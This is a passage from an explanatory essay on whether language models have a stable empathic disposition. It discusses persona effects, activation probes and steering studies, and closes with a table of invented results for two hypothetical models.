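| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An adviser who tells a client to give away half the money is doing the job badly, so Scout and the Mistral models may be responding sensibly to each role. But none of their figures should be taken on its own as the model's generosity.

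Roles change tone as well. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, began prompts to Llama 3.1 8B with a short description of who the model was. They used software to score each reply's emotional reaction from 0 to 2. Compared with "You are a person", the word "cynical" lowered the average score by 0.55 and "empathetic" raised it by 0.175. Calling the model a psychotherapist lowered the average slightly.

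Not every role has such an effect. Cook and colleagues also gave models 60 detailed personas with jobs, ages and home towns. Differences between the personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% in any of the other six models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, still offered 45% but defended the offer in an accountant's language. An agreeable persona also had only a small effect on whether models gave in to users. Together, these results suggest that roles change wording more easily than decisions, which is a problem for a test of tone because tone consists of wording.

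The opposing view is that a tendency is real whatever produced it. A hotel receptionist who greets every guest warmly because the manager insists still has a tendency to greet guests warmly. Likewise, if developers train a model to use a warmer tone, users will get warmer replies. If almost everyone uses a chatbot under the same developer instructions, the character those instructions produce is the one that matters to users.

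This seems right for the behavioural tendency, since the definition of a disposition doesn't specify its cause. But the cause still matters for predicting behaviour in other settings. The receptionist may be curt off duty, and a model may be curt when a company deploys it as an insurance clerk. Both views are therefore reasons to measure the choice rate with no role and then under several ordinary roles. If the rate stays between 70% and 85%, the model has the tendency across those roles. If it ranges from 20% to 97%, the tendency can only be described for a specific role.

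### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity might show whether anything stable underlies its choices. At each layer of its computation, the model represents the text as lists of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from those numbers.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the emotion in short descriptions of a situation. The best probe chose the correct emotion from ten options 63.6% of the time. A classifier that used only the words in the text reached 54.6%, nine percentage points lower.

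The researchers also recorded the model's attention, the weight it gives each earlier token as it writes the next one. Emotion-related words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. However, the researchers had instructed the model to rate how emotional the situation was, which could explain the extra attention to those words. Instructing it only to reply would have been a better test.

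Bollepally and colleagues compared the activations for each message and its reply. In 77% of cases, the user's emotion was weaker in the reply, and the drop was largest for anger. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a reply meant to comfort an angry person shouldn't sound angry.

The researchers didn't change the model's activations, so the study can't show that the emotional information affected the reply. They say so, and they also reject any implication of human-like feeling. A model would need the same information to write a descriptive response such as "You are describing grief". Like a good score on a test of cognitive empathy, the probe is evidence that the model could respond to the emotion.

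To find out whether an internal pattern affects the output, researchers change it. The usual method, called steering, is

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation, v is a direction associated with empathy, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. A common way to find v is to subtract the average activation for texts with little empathy from the average for texts with a lot.

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) found such directions in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the direction for sharing feelings. On a scale from 0 to 2, an automatic score for emotional response rose by 0.29 in Qwen2.5, 0.11 in Llama 3.1 and 0.05 in Gemma 2. These increases are about 26%, 8% and 4% of the natural difference between replies to emotional and neutral messages. Readers may not notice even the largest one. Jisun asked six people to compare replies, but they did little better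 than chance in a preliminary check with pairs written to differ in warmth, so their judgments couldn't show whether readers notice the change.

Steering can also have side effects. Ha and colleagues steered Llama with a direction for asking about the person's feelings and experiences. The score for such questions rose by 0.57, but the score for emotional reaction fell by 0.225. The questions may have left less room for condolences.

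The comparison with personas bears more directly on dispositions. Prompts such as "You are a cynical person" changed the empathy scores a lot, but only about 3% of the resulting change in activations lay along the three empathy directions. That is still well above chance, since three random directions among 4,096 would capture less than 0.1% of a change spread evenly over all of them. A persona also alters vocabulary and style, and those changes count towards the other 97%. But when personas changed the tone, activations mostly moved little along the direction for emotional reaction, whereas steering Llama and Mistral changed both the tone and the activations along that direction, so a model can apparently reach a similar tone through different internal changes.

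*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) draws a bolder conclusion. It reports that a single direction carried over to dialogues that hadn't been used to build it, and infers that models store an empathic stance as a compact "behavioral prototype". This is compatible with the persona results if adding the direction changes the tone but the model usually sets its tone in another way. The direction's effect when researchers add it may therefore not explain the choices the model makes without it.

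What a direction measures also depends on the texts used to find it. Cadile trained probes on texts that other models had written under instructions to put either human wellbeing or efficiency first. At the best layers, the probes separated 15 new pairs almost perfectly. But when Cadile scored 12 replies with one of these probes, even the empathic replies scored negative, though less so than the others. Cadile suggests that the probe measures an "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy. Steering with such directions succeeded in 65% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 62% for Phi-3. Qwen put the coins first when steered one way and went to help the person being harassed when steered the other way.

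None of these experiments steered a model as it chose between empathic and descriptive responses. In the nearest equivalent, Cook and colleagues built a direction from pairs of currency-trading prompts that called the model either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". Adding it changed offers in the undisguised dictator game, and extreme steering towards fairness made even Gemma 3 share. The same internal change therefore affected choices in a setting that looked quite different, as a general preference should. But the prompts described a kind of agent, so the steering may have made the model adopt a character rather than changed such a preference.

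### Two models with the same choice rate

Here are invented results for two models. Both choose the empathic option in 78% of emotional scenarios.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic choices in emotional scenarios | 78% | 78% |
| Bakery controls, choosing the task that adds something | 52% | 76% |
| Lowest and highest rate over ten wordings | 72%, 83% | 41%, 97% |
| Rate when told to expect description, or empathy | 74%, 81% | 38%, 95% |
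| Correlation between choice rates and tone of free replies | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Tone of free replies to emotional and factual messages, from 1 to 5 | 3.9, 1.6 | 2.3, 2.2 |
| Rate in the role of a nurse, or an insurance clerk | 84%, 69% | 97%, 22% |
| Rate with an instruction to keep to the facts | 9% | 11% |

Model X's results are evidence of a behavioural tendency. Its preference for the option that adds something nearly disappears in the controls, so the feelings affect its choices. With 100 answers per wording, chance alone could produce a range of 11 points across wordings. Its choices also predict how it writes, as its free replies are warm towards people in distress and plain towards people who want a fact.

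The results don't establish a preference for empathy, because model X follows a plain instruction to the contrary almost every time. It might still favour empathy over weaker demands, such as including a few extra facts in a short reply, but someone would have to test that.

Model Y chooses the option that adds something almost as often when the subject is rye bread. Its rate changes with the wording, the stated expectation and the role, and 78% is only the average over the prompts the researcher happened to write. Users who brought it their troubles would get lukewarm replies. Model Y may well have a different disposition, which is to choose whichever option its prompt presents as the better answer.
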